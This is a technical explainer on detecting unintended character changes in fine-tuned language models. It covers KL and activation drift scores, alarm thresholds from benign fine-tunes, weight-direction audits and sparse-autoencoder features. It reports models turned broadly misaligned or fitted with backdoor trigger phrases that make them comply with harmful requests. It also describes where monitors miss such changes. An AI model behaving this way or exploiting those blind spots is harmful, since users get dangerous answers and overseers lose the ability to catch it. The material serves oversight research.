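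The best measurement of how much so few tokens can matter comes from mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. On answers to competition problems, Jensen–Shannon divergence from the pretrained model was near zero at more than 98% of token positions for the first version and more than 83% for the second. The team then had the first version write answers, but replaced some of its tokens with the pretrained model's choices where the two models disagreed most. Replacing an average of 29 tokens per answer, about 5%, cut accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, the pretrained model's original level. Inserting 38 of the first version's tokens into each of the pretrained model's answers raised accuracy from 8.2% to above 25%.

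Most of the replacement tokens looked like reasonable alternatives, but they sent the rest of the solution in a different direction. The team measured only problem-solving, so it is unknown whether a trait such as honesty can depend on equally few tokens. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did. If a fine-tune changed only 29 tokens per answer, a mean score measured against a low-noise baseline could still detect it. Detection is harder when small, harmless changes at the other positions add up to more than the changes at those 29.

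To find decisive words, a developer can record the largest KL at any position in each response instead of the average. In the medicine example, that maximum is 2.65 nats, more than 50 times the style change's typical value per token. Work on compressed models gives some evidence that such peaks fall in meaningful places. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a model with a version stored at lower precision and averaged the KL over every occurrence of each word. The averages were highest for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. Averaging over occurrences gives a steadier result than a single maximum, but it can mislead because a word's importance depends on where it appears. The Qwen team found that "the" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, even though the two models agreed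 on most uses of it.

In fine-tuned and updated models, many peaks in KL come from formatting. Kempf and colleagues searched for the positions where two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite disagreed most. They divided the KL at each position by the models' combined entropy, which favours places where both models are confident and choose differently. They had each model write 20 continuations from those positions. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether an equation began with one dollar sign or two, and whether a heading had a particular symbol in front of it. The two releases consistently made different choices, so the KL was very large even though it didn't indicate anything about character.

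The largest value is also unstable. *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports the distribution of KL for eleven compressed versions of one model. These are four of them.

| Mean KL | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.164 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 28.2 |
| 0.217 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| 0.361 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 17.6 |
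| 0.933 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 23.8 |

Of the eleven versions, the one with the lowest mean has the highest maximum. The 99th percentile ranks the versions in the same order as the mean, so here it adds no information about which one changed most. But the version in the second row has a higher 99.9th percentile than the version in the last row, whose mean is more than four times as large. Something unusual happens on a small share of the second-row version's tokens, and the mean doesn't reflect it. The post doesn't establish whether those tokens matter to a user.

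A developer can also narrow the search by position, reporting KL separately for the first five or ten tokens because refusals depend so much on their opening words. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) warns against stopping there, since two models may agree on the first token and still differ in how they hedge or justify an answer. The safety change in *SAVeR²*, for example, produces sustained KL well past the opening. Plotting the average KL at every position covers both early and later changes with almost no extra work, although it still averages over prompts.

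Activation scores have the same problem when a developer averages the vectors over all the tokens in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that averaging can dilute the signal, and that the last token of the prompt often carries the information most relevant to how the answer begins. Using only that token avoids the dilution but misses behavior that is determined halfway through the answer.

### Small movement in a sensitive direction

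A change can affect every prompt and answer and still look small if it lies in a direction to which the model's behaviour is very sensitive. The Fisher approximation shows why this can happen for weights, and Nadaf tested the equivalent for activations. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed one small set of directions from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0% across 83 groups of test questions, and the answers became more coherent. Adding the same directions to the untouched model made it misaligned, and adding them more strongly increased the misalignment.

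The directions overlap with one that other researchers had linked to assistant-like behaviour, so removing them might have worked by disrupting the assistant's behaviour in general. Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking out that overlap, and misalignment stayed at 0.0%. In both experiments, the fine-tune could still move the model in most of the space, which could have raised a general drift score without making the model misaligned.

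Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found larger movement alongside smaller changes in behaviour. They compared 357 models, consisting of six small assistants and versions of them fine-tuned with LoRA. The training data was 1,000 harmless questions and answers, in English or translated into one of eight other languages. They measured how often each model complied with 440 harmful requests. The table gives compliance with the English requests for three of the assistants.

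| Model | Before | Tuned in English | Tuned in Portuguese | Tuned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Training in Portuguese or Hindi changed how Gemma and Llama responded to English requests more than training in English did. Qwen became less compliant, even with harmless requests, so its general performance may simply have been getting worse.

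To see what had happened inside the models, Hawkins and colleagues took 44 harmful and 44 harmless prompts and recorded the activation at the last token of each, four fifths of the way through the layers. The average for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones gives a safety direction, v. They measured how far fine-tuning moved it:

Δv = v(after) − v(before)

and then reduced Δv to two principal components before taking its length. In five of the six assistants, training in English moved v the farthest, yet it often left compliance closest to the original rate. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest increases in compliance. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, the smallest movements went with more refusals, and larger ones with a return towards normal. The two smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent pattern.

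This is weaker evidence against activation drift in general than it first appears. Δv covers only the gap between two groups of prompts, so a push that moves both groups equally cancels out, as a uniform shift does under centring. Reducing Δv to two components discards more of the movement. The comparison also used English prompts, whose activations unsurprisingly moved most after training on English text. The experiment does show that a measure aimed at safety can rank fine-tunes in the wrong order. A threshold on the length of Δv would have flagged many of the English fine-tunes before those whose behaviour had changed more.

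The results also strongly support including several languages in a stratified score. Training the larger Gemma model in languages other than English generally made it less willing to comply with harmful requests in English, so it would have looked safer on an English-only test. But compliance rose sharply in the language of training. The Portuguese version complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had.

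A developer can detect a small movement along a sensitive direction by measuring outputs, because KL divergence will rise on the prompts where the movement has a large effect on the answers. This takes more compute than reading activations, and it requires prompts that reveal the change. Measuring movement along chosen directions takes less compute, but someone has to choose them, and a direction for harmful requests is of little use for detecting a change in flattery.

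### When the broader change is the smaller one

Work on emergent misalignment suggests that a smaller weight change can have wider effects than a larger one. As Kaczér and colleagues describe it, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model needs a smaller parameter change, measured by its norm, to become misaligned in general than to become misaligned only in the subject of its training data. General misalignment is also more stable. A KL penalty that holds the model near its reference suppresses the spread to other subjects, but the misalignment generalises again after very little training without the penalty.

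A toy example with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows how this can happen. Suppose the amount of harm in medical answers is 2a + b, the amount in all other answers is 2a − b, and training on bad medical advice raises the first to 1.

| Solution | a | b | Harm in medical answers | Harm in other answers | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
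| Narrow | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |

The general solution is the shortest weight change that reaches the target, and gradient descent from zero finds it, because a is the more effective of the two weights. The narrow solution has to use b to cancel the harm that a causes in other answers, which makes the change 25% longer. A strong penalty on changes to the other answers would lead training to the narrow solution. If the developer then removes the penalty and training pushes medical harm from 1 to 1.5, the weights move in the direction of the general solution, and harm in other answers rises from 0 to 0.3.

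Real models have billions of weights, and the example shows only that the result is possible. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary training favours the general solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned on other subjects. They found no meaningful difference between the runs.

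Weight norm is therefore an unreliable measure of breadth, even when the training data, method and model are the same. Of two fine-tunes on the same bad medical advice, the one with the larger norm could harm only people who ask about medicine, while the one with the smaller norm could harm people who ask about anything. Mean KL on a broad prompt set would probably rank the two correctly, because the broadly harmful model changes its answers to more of the prompts. But the narrowly harmful model would then get a low score even though it still gives bad medical advice.

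## Setting an alarm and finding what changed

No drift score has a fixed alarm threshold, because the same KL or activation shift can be routine for one model and alarming for another. A developer has to measure how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the model in question and flag only scores above that range. An alarm means only that the model moved further than usual. Finding out what changed takes more work, and several methods can help without a list of traits to test for.

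### A threshold from harmless fine-tunes

The developer fine-tunes the reference model several times on harmless data, using the same method, learning rate, number of steps and typical answer length as in the real run. The developer repeats some of these runs with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, to see how much of the variation in scores is due to chance. The developer then scores every model on the same prompts.

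The simplest rule is to flag a new model only if it scores higher than every harmless run. If a new harmless model is no different from the n harmless runs, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring highest. With six runs, the false positive rate is 14%, and lowering it to 5% takes 19 runs.

With fewer runs, the developer can set the threshold at the mean plus K standard deviations. Suppose six harmless runs score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.17. The mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.026, so K = 3 gives a threshold of 0.21. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of harmless models would exceed the threshold at K = 3, and about 6% at K = 2. The rate at K = 3 would be only 0.13% if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, but six runs give only rough estimates of them.

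Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, apply a rule like this to behaviour instead of drift. Their benchmark tests whether an AI system can predict from the training data which failures a fine-tune will cause, so they had to define when a failure such as deception had become more common. For each of 16 failures, a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, and one option per question is misaligned. They compare answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning. With this many answers, a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

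Chen and colleagues therefore also require the rise to exceed what benign fine-tuning produces in the same model. They fine-tune each model on six sets of 1,000 checked questions and answers about astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. The threshold for each failure is the mean shift over these six runs plus K standard deviations.

Chen and colleagues choose K by dividing the six datasets into two groups of three in every possible way, computing a threshold from one group, and counting how many results in the other group exceed it. They then take the smallest K that keeps the average false positive rate at or below 5%. A developer could choose K for a drift score the same way. Chen and colleagues estimate that their full procedure has a false positive rate of 0.76% on new benign data.

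The choice of harmless data still matters. Leaving out the health dataset lowered the threshold, which changed 8 of the 426 test results from "no increase" to "increase". The six harmless datasets are also very alike, since all consist of factual questions and answers. A harmless fine-tune that teaches a new writing style could easily move a model further than any of them, so a developer who trains for style needs harmless style data in the baseline too.

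Chen and colleagues varied the dataset but not the seed. If a developer has enough compute for only a dozen runs, varying the dataset is probably the better priority. Three datasets with four seeds each give 12 scores, but if the subject of the data affects drift much more than the seed does, those 12 scores contain little more information than three would. Six datasets with two seeds each would make better use of the same compute.

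A matched benign control, as in EMERGE, is a stricter comparison because it also holds the prompts fixed. However, a developer who believes the training data is harmless has no obvious harmless version to substitute. The developer could train on the reference model's own answers to the same prompts, but the model has little to learn from them. This control will therefore usually drift less than a useful fine-tune, and a threshold based on it would flag too many models.

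### When harmless data changes behaviour

A baseline is only useful if its runs didn't change the model's character, and harmless training data doesn't guarantee that. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) introduce SafeTune, a library for measuring and repairing safety losses after fine-tuning, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They used LoRA to fine-tune four assistants on ordinary data and measured how often each refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives each assistant's refusal rate before fine-tuning, then the change in percentage points.

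| Model | Before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 models refused less often after fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the large ones are unlikely to be. The subject of the training data alone doesn't predict how much refusals fall, since training on code barely affected Qwen but cut the smaller Llama model's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%.

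One such run in the baseline can raise the threshold too high to catch damaged models. Suppose the developer adds a seventh run to the six in the earlier example, and this run loses most of its refusals and has a drift score of 0.60. The mean rises to 0.20 and the standard deviation to 0.18, so the threshold at K = 3 rises from 0.21 to 0.73. The alarm would not flag the seventh run itself, because its score is below the new threshold.

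The developer should therefore run the trait panel on every baseline model and leave out any that changed. A single safety benchmark isn't enough for this check. After training on medical data, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another.

A general benchmark can also miss damage specific to the subject of the training data. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The percentages suggest there were only 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to none. The rise in biased answers is better evidence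 of a change, but most of the model's answers to these prompts were already biased before fine-tuning.

The fine-tunes that people share online vary just as much. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues collected 121 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face for *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). They gave each one 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Average compliance rose in many categories, with relatively large increases in Qwen for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Average compliance with requests to infringe copyright fell in both families. In many categories the standard deviation across models was larger than the average shift, so the average is a poor guide to how any one fine-tune changed.

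This collection shows how varied real fine-tunes are, but it wouldn't make a good baseline of harmless fine-tunes. Judging by their names, some of the models were trained on insecure code or poisoned data, and others were trained to improve safety. Eleven of the Qwen models also appear to be checkpoints from one run, so the collection provides fewer than 213 independent results.

A panel can be used to remove baseline runs in which a listed trait changed, but it can't reveal a change in an unlisted trait. If every ordinary fine-tune makes a model slightly more flattering, and the panel has no test for flattery, the baseline will include that change. The alarm can detect only models that changed more than the baseline runs did.

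### How often an alarm will be right

Most fine-tunes that a developer checks will probably not have changed in character, so even with a low false positive rate, many of the alarms can be false. For illustration only, the table assumes that 50 of 1,000 fine-tunes have changed and uses the error rates that Nghiem and colleagues found for the mean activation shift and the single LoRA norm.

| | Activation shift | LoRA norm |
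|---|---|---|
| Changed models detected | 76% of 50 = 38 | 49.8% of 50 ≈ 25 |
| Unchanged models flagged | 2% of 950 = 19 | 16.7% of 950 ≈ 159 |
| Total alarms | 57 | 184 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |

Two in three alarms from the activation shift are correct, which easily justifies investigating every one. A developer using the LoRA norm would investigate 184 models to find 25 changed ones, and would miss another 25. If six out of seven investigations find nothing wrong, people may well stop taking the alarm seriously.

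The activation shift would probably perform worse in practice, because most of the safe models in that experiment had barely changed. If the false positive rate were 10% instead of 2%, there would be 95 false alarms, and only 29% of alarms would be correct. The changed models in the experiment were also broadly misaligned, so the detection rate for a narrower change would be lower.

Information about the training data can improve these odds. Chen and colleagues built a forecaster in which one language model inspects the dataset and another rates how strongly and broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with past results. On new models and new data, its predictions of which failures would increase had an AUROC of 0.80. If a forecast like this identified a group of datasets for which 20% of fine-tunes change, instead of 5%, the error rates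 in the table imply that 90% of activation alarms and 43% of LoRA-norm alarms in that group would be right. A developer with limited time should investigate those alarms first.

### Reading the panel and the score together

The panel and the drift score can each be quiet or raise an alarm, which gives four combinations.

| Trait panel | Drift score | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
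| Quiet | Low | No broad change, though a targeted shift is possible | Test the situations where a narrow change would do most harm, then release |
| Quiet | High | A harmless change in style or skill, or a change in an unlisted trait | Delay release, compare with a matched benign control and find out what changed |
| Alarm | Low | A targeted shift, or noise in the panel | Repeat the panel test with more samples, and act on the result if it holds |
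| Alarm | High | A listed trait changed, and others may have too | Fix the known problem and check whether it explains the drift |

A drift score is most useful as a backstop when drift is high but the trait panel raises no alarm, because the developer would otherwise have released the model. A panel alarm still matters when drift is low, because a targeted shift produces that combination. The developer therefore shouldn't dismiss the panel alarm, average the two results, or require both alarms before acting.

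However, KL can sometimes expose an error in the panel. If the developer measures it on the panel's own prompts and finds a mean of 0.02 nats per response, the rate of any behaviour on those prompts can have changed by at most 10 percentage points. If the panel shows a rise of 30 points, either one of the measurements is wrong or the panel's sample is too small.

When both alarms go off, the listed trait may explain only part of the drift. For example, a model that became more sycophantic might also have become more secretive, and a developer who assumes that sycophancy explains all the drift might fix only that. Geometry can help show how much of the activation shift the panel leaves unexplained.

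### Removing the part that the panel explains

The calculation below is a derivation and has not been tested as a way to detect unlisted traits. It uses the mean activation shift δ at one layer and, for each trait on the panel, a direction at the same layer. The developer builds each direction from contrasting prompts, as in Nghiem and colleagues' trait alarm.

For one trait with direction v, the part of δ that lies along v is

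p = v (v·δ) / ‖v‖²

and the remainder is r = δ − p. For several traits, put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V. If none of them is a combination of the others, then

p = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀδ

The remainder is perpendicular to every trait direction, so Pythagoras's theorem applies:

‖δ‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖r‖²

If the shift has a length of 10 and the part along the panel's directions has a length of 6, the remainder has a length of √(100 − 36) = 8. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the shift. The panel accounts for 36% of that squared length, and the other 64% is unexplained.

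The matrix formula is needed because trait directions usually overlap. Suppose honesty points along (1, 0, 0), harmlessness along (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the shift is (6, 0, 8). The shift extends 6 along honesty and 4.8 along harmlessness. Subtracting both squares from 100 leaves 40.96, which gives a remainder of 6.4. The matrix formula gives the correct remainder, 8. The first result is too small because the subtraction counts the overlap twice.

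Nearly every successful fine-tune will have a large remainder, because changes in style, format and subject knowledge mostly lie outside the panel's directions. A large remainder is therefore not suspicious in itself. The developer should also compute the remainder for the harmless baseline runs, and flag only a value above their range. With a matched benign control, the developer can subtract the control's mean shift from δ before computing the remainder, which removes much of what both runs learned from the prompts.

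A small remainder can't rule out a change in an unlisted trait either. Traits overlap inside a model, so a change in secretiveness might lie mostly along the honesty direction, and the calculation would remove most of it as if it were a change in honesty. A vector's length is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. The calculation is therefore most useful for choosing which models to investigate and for supplying a vector, r, to examine.

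In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used the one-direction formula to replace the part of a fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the average shift with the corresponding part from the original model. This made three small models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, so the shift direction contained something the models had learned. But the researchers didn't remove trait directions or look for unlisted traits in what was left.

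### Directions in the weight change

To interpret an alarm without naming traits, the developer can start with the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, assume that the strongest directions of the weight change correspond to behaviours the model learned, and look for text that activates those directions. The method has four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones for two matrices: the one that produces the attention block's output and the one that produces the feed-forward block's output.
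2. Apply the singular value decomposition to each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run a large set of conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, find the ten conversations whose activations point most strongly along it and the ten that point most strongly the opposite way.
4. Have a language model summarise what each group of conversations has in common, then read the summaries.

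Zhong and Raghunathan applied this to the assistant versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million conversations. Twenty-six of Qwen's directions had summaries that mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. They then gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. They had thus found, and then confirmed, a habit that a trait panel would probably not include.

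Developers can also use the method while a model is running. They record the normal range of activations along each direction and flag any text whose activations fall outside it. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of the conversations containing the phrase, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to the trigger words being common in ordinary conversations.

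They also compared the method with measuring only the size of the difference between the two models' activations on each prompt. On five backdoored models, the weight directions caught 98.7% to 100% of the triggered prompts. At a 2% false positive rate, the size of the difference caught more than 96% in two of the models but only 11.5%, 19.8% and 51.8% in the other three.

However, an audit using this method can find only behaviours that appear in the conversations it searches. If none of the million conversations contains the backdoor phrase, the backdoor's direction may be among those the developer examines, but the summary will describe something else. Many summaries are also vague. Between 47% and 67% contained the word "multilingual", from which a developer can learn very little about character.

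The strongest directions don't reliably match the training data. Political material made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but no summary mentioned politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% but appeared in three summaries. The missing political directions aren't necessarily an error, because training on a topic doesn't always change a model's behaviour. But a developer can't treat the absence of a summary as evidence that nothing changed.

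### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues start from activations and need no text related to the fine-tuning data. Their method relies on narrow fine-tuning leaving a constant trace in the activations, even while the model processes ordinary web pages.

One way to find what changed is to run 10,000 random web texts through the models from before and after fine-tuning, record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, and average the difference between the models at each position. There are two ways to interpret the average difference. One is to insert it into a prompt designed to make the model name what a vector represents, which produces a list of related words. The other is to add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 ordinary prompts, increasing the strength until just before the answers stop making sense. This exaggerates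 whatever fine-tuning added.

For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the word list included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When researchers exaggerated the difference, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with investment advice. The first few tokens are therefore very useful for interpreting a drift score, even though a developer may want to leave them out when calculating it.

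To test the method, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent that did not know how the model had been trained. The agent could also send five prompts to both models. It correctly identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation differences. The advantage was proportionally larger for details, where the first agent earned high grades for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

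These results overstate how much the method would help someone who ran the training. That person already knows the subject of the training data, and an agent could pass on the misaligned models just by identifying that subject. A useful finding for a backstop would be something the developer did not intend, such as a general tendency to favour risk in a model trained on finance. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably noticed misaligned data or strange behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

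Ordinary fine-tuning may also leave a much weaker trace. When Minder and colleagues trained models on false facts and mixed in one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples, the trace shrank substantially. When they mixed in equal amounts, the agent no longer passed on average in any setting. The general training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant left little or no detectable trace. The method is therefore best suited to narrow fine-tunes, such as a customer's medical or financial model, and least suited to major updates of a general assistant.

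### Comparing features before and after

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent or feature, has its own direction, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. Comparing features before and after fine-tuning can turn one long difference vector into a list of ideas a person might understand.

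Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and used it to study emergent misalignment:

1. They ran 44 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and computed the average change in each latent.
2. They ranked the latents by how much they had increased and kept 1,000.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations, had a judge rate the answers for misalignment, and narrowed the list to the ten latents with the strongest effect.
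4. They interpreted these ten by reading the texts that activated them most.

One of the ten, the toxic persona latent, was active in every misaligned model examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The most relevant latents rose so consistently that their average increase on a single prompt could separate aligned from misaligned models. In some cases the toxic persona latent revealed misalignment before the behavioural test did.

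Step 3 needs a named behaviour, because the judge has to know what to look for. A developer with an unexplained alarm can do the other steps, but must then read up to 1,000 feature descriptions without knowing which matter. The length of the list is a serious obstacle, because fine-tuning on a new subject raises many features unrelated to character.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reduces this problem with a comparison in which shifts due only to the subject of the training cancel out, leaving those specific to the misaligned training. A developer with a matched benign control could make a similar comparison. The study then selects features by hand, favouring descriptions that mention harmful content, manipulation or mockery. A backstop should skip this filtering by theme or apply it loosely, because a list of worrying themes is another trait panel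 and can omit the feature that matters.

Features that became less active are also worth checking, because a developer who looks only at increases can miss an important change. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the latent that decreased most in misaligned models relative to controls was one associated with the helpful assistant persona. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1%, a stronger effect than any other latent had.

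Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), who also worked on the persona research, point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour. They took prompts to which a misaligned model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and estimated how much each latent contributed to the bad answer. The top 100 latents by this estimate included more that could control misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. They expect ranking by change to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when the model learns many things at once.

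Their alternative requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it can't give the first sign of a problem. It is more useful once the developer has found a few strange answers and wants to know what caused them. Even then, one feature may affect several traits. The same "provocative" latent ranked first for both broad misalignment and undesirable validation of users' beliefs, and adding it increased both.

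The autoencoder also limits what this method can find. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that an autoencoder won't learn a feature for a behaviour that is almost absent from its training data. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on pretraining text, which works well when fine-tuning reactivates a concept the model had already learned. A new behaviour might instead appear as small changes scattered across unrelated features.

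### From a clue to a test

Asking the model what changed is not yet reliable. Yoshida and colleagues trained small add-on networks that make a fine-tuned model describe its own safety changes. For new models and new categories of harm, their best version correctly said whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither 56% of the time for Qwen and 52% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 48% and 51% of the time. The question also has to name a category, so the method can't reveal a trait that nobody thought to ask about.

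The summaries, word lists and features are also only clues. To confirm one, the developer should write a test for the suspected trait, as Zhong and Raghunathan did for emoji, and run it on the reference model, the fine-tuned model and a matched benign control. The test needs new prompts, because those that produced the clue will tend to exaggerate the effect. If only the fine-tuned model has changed, the alarm reflected a real change in character, and the developer can add the test to the panel for later models. If the control has changed by the same amount, the prompts or training settings are a more likely cause than the content of the answers.

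When the change is real and harmful, further training can sometimes reverse it. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 benign examples. The drift score may not fall after the repair, because the repair is also fine-tuning and can move the model further from the reference. The developer should therefore judge the repair by the new test, including prompts close to the original training data, where misalignment can remain after it has disappeared elsewhere.
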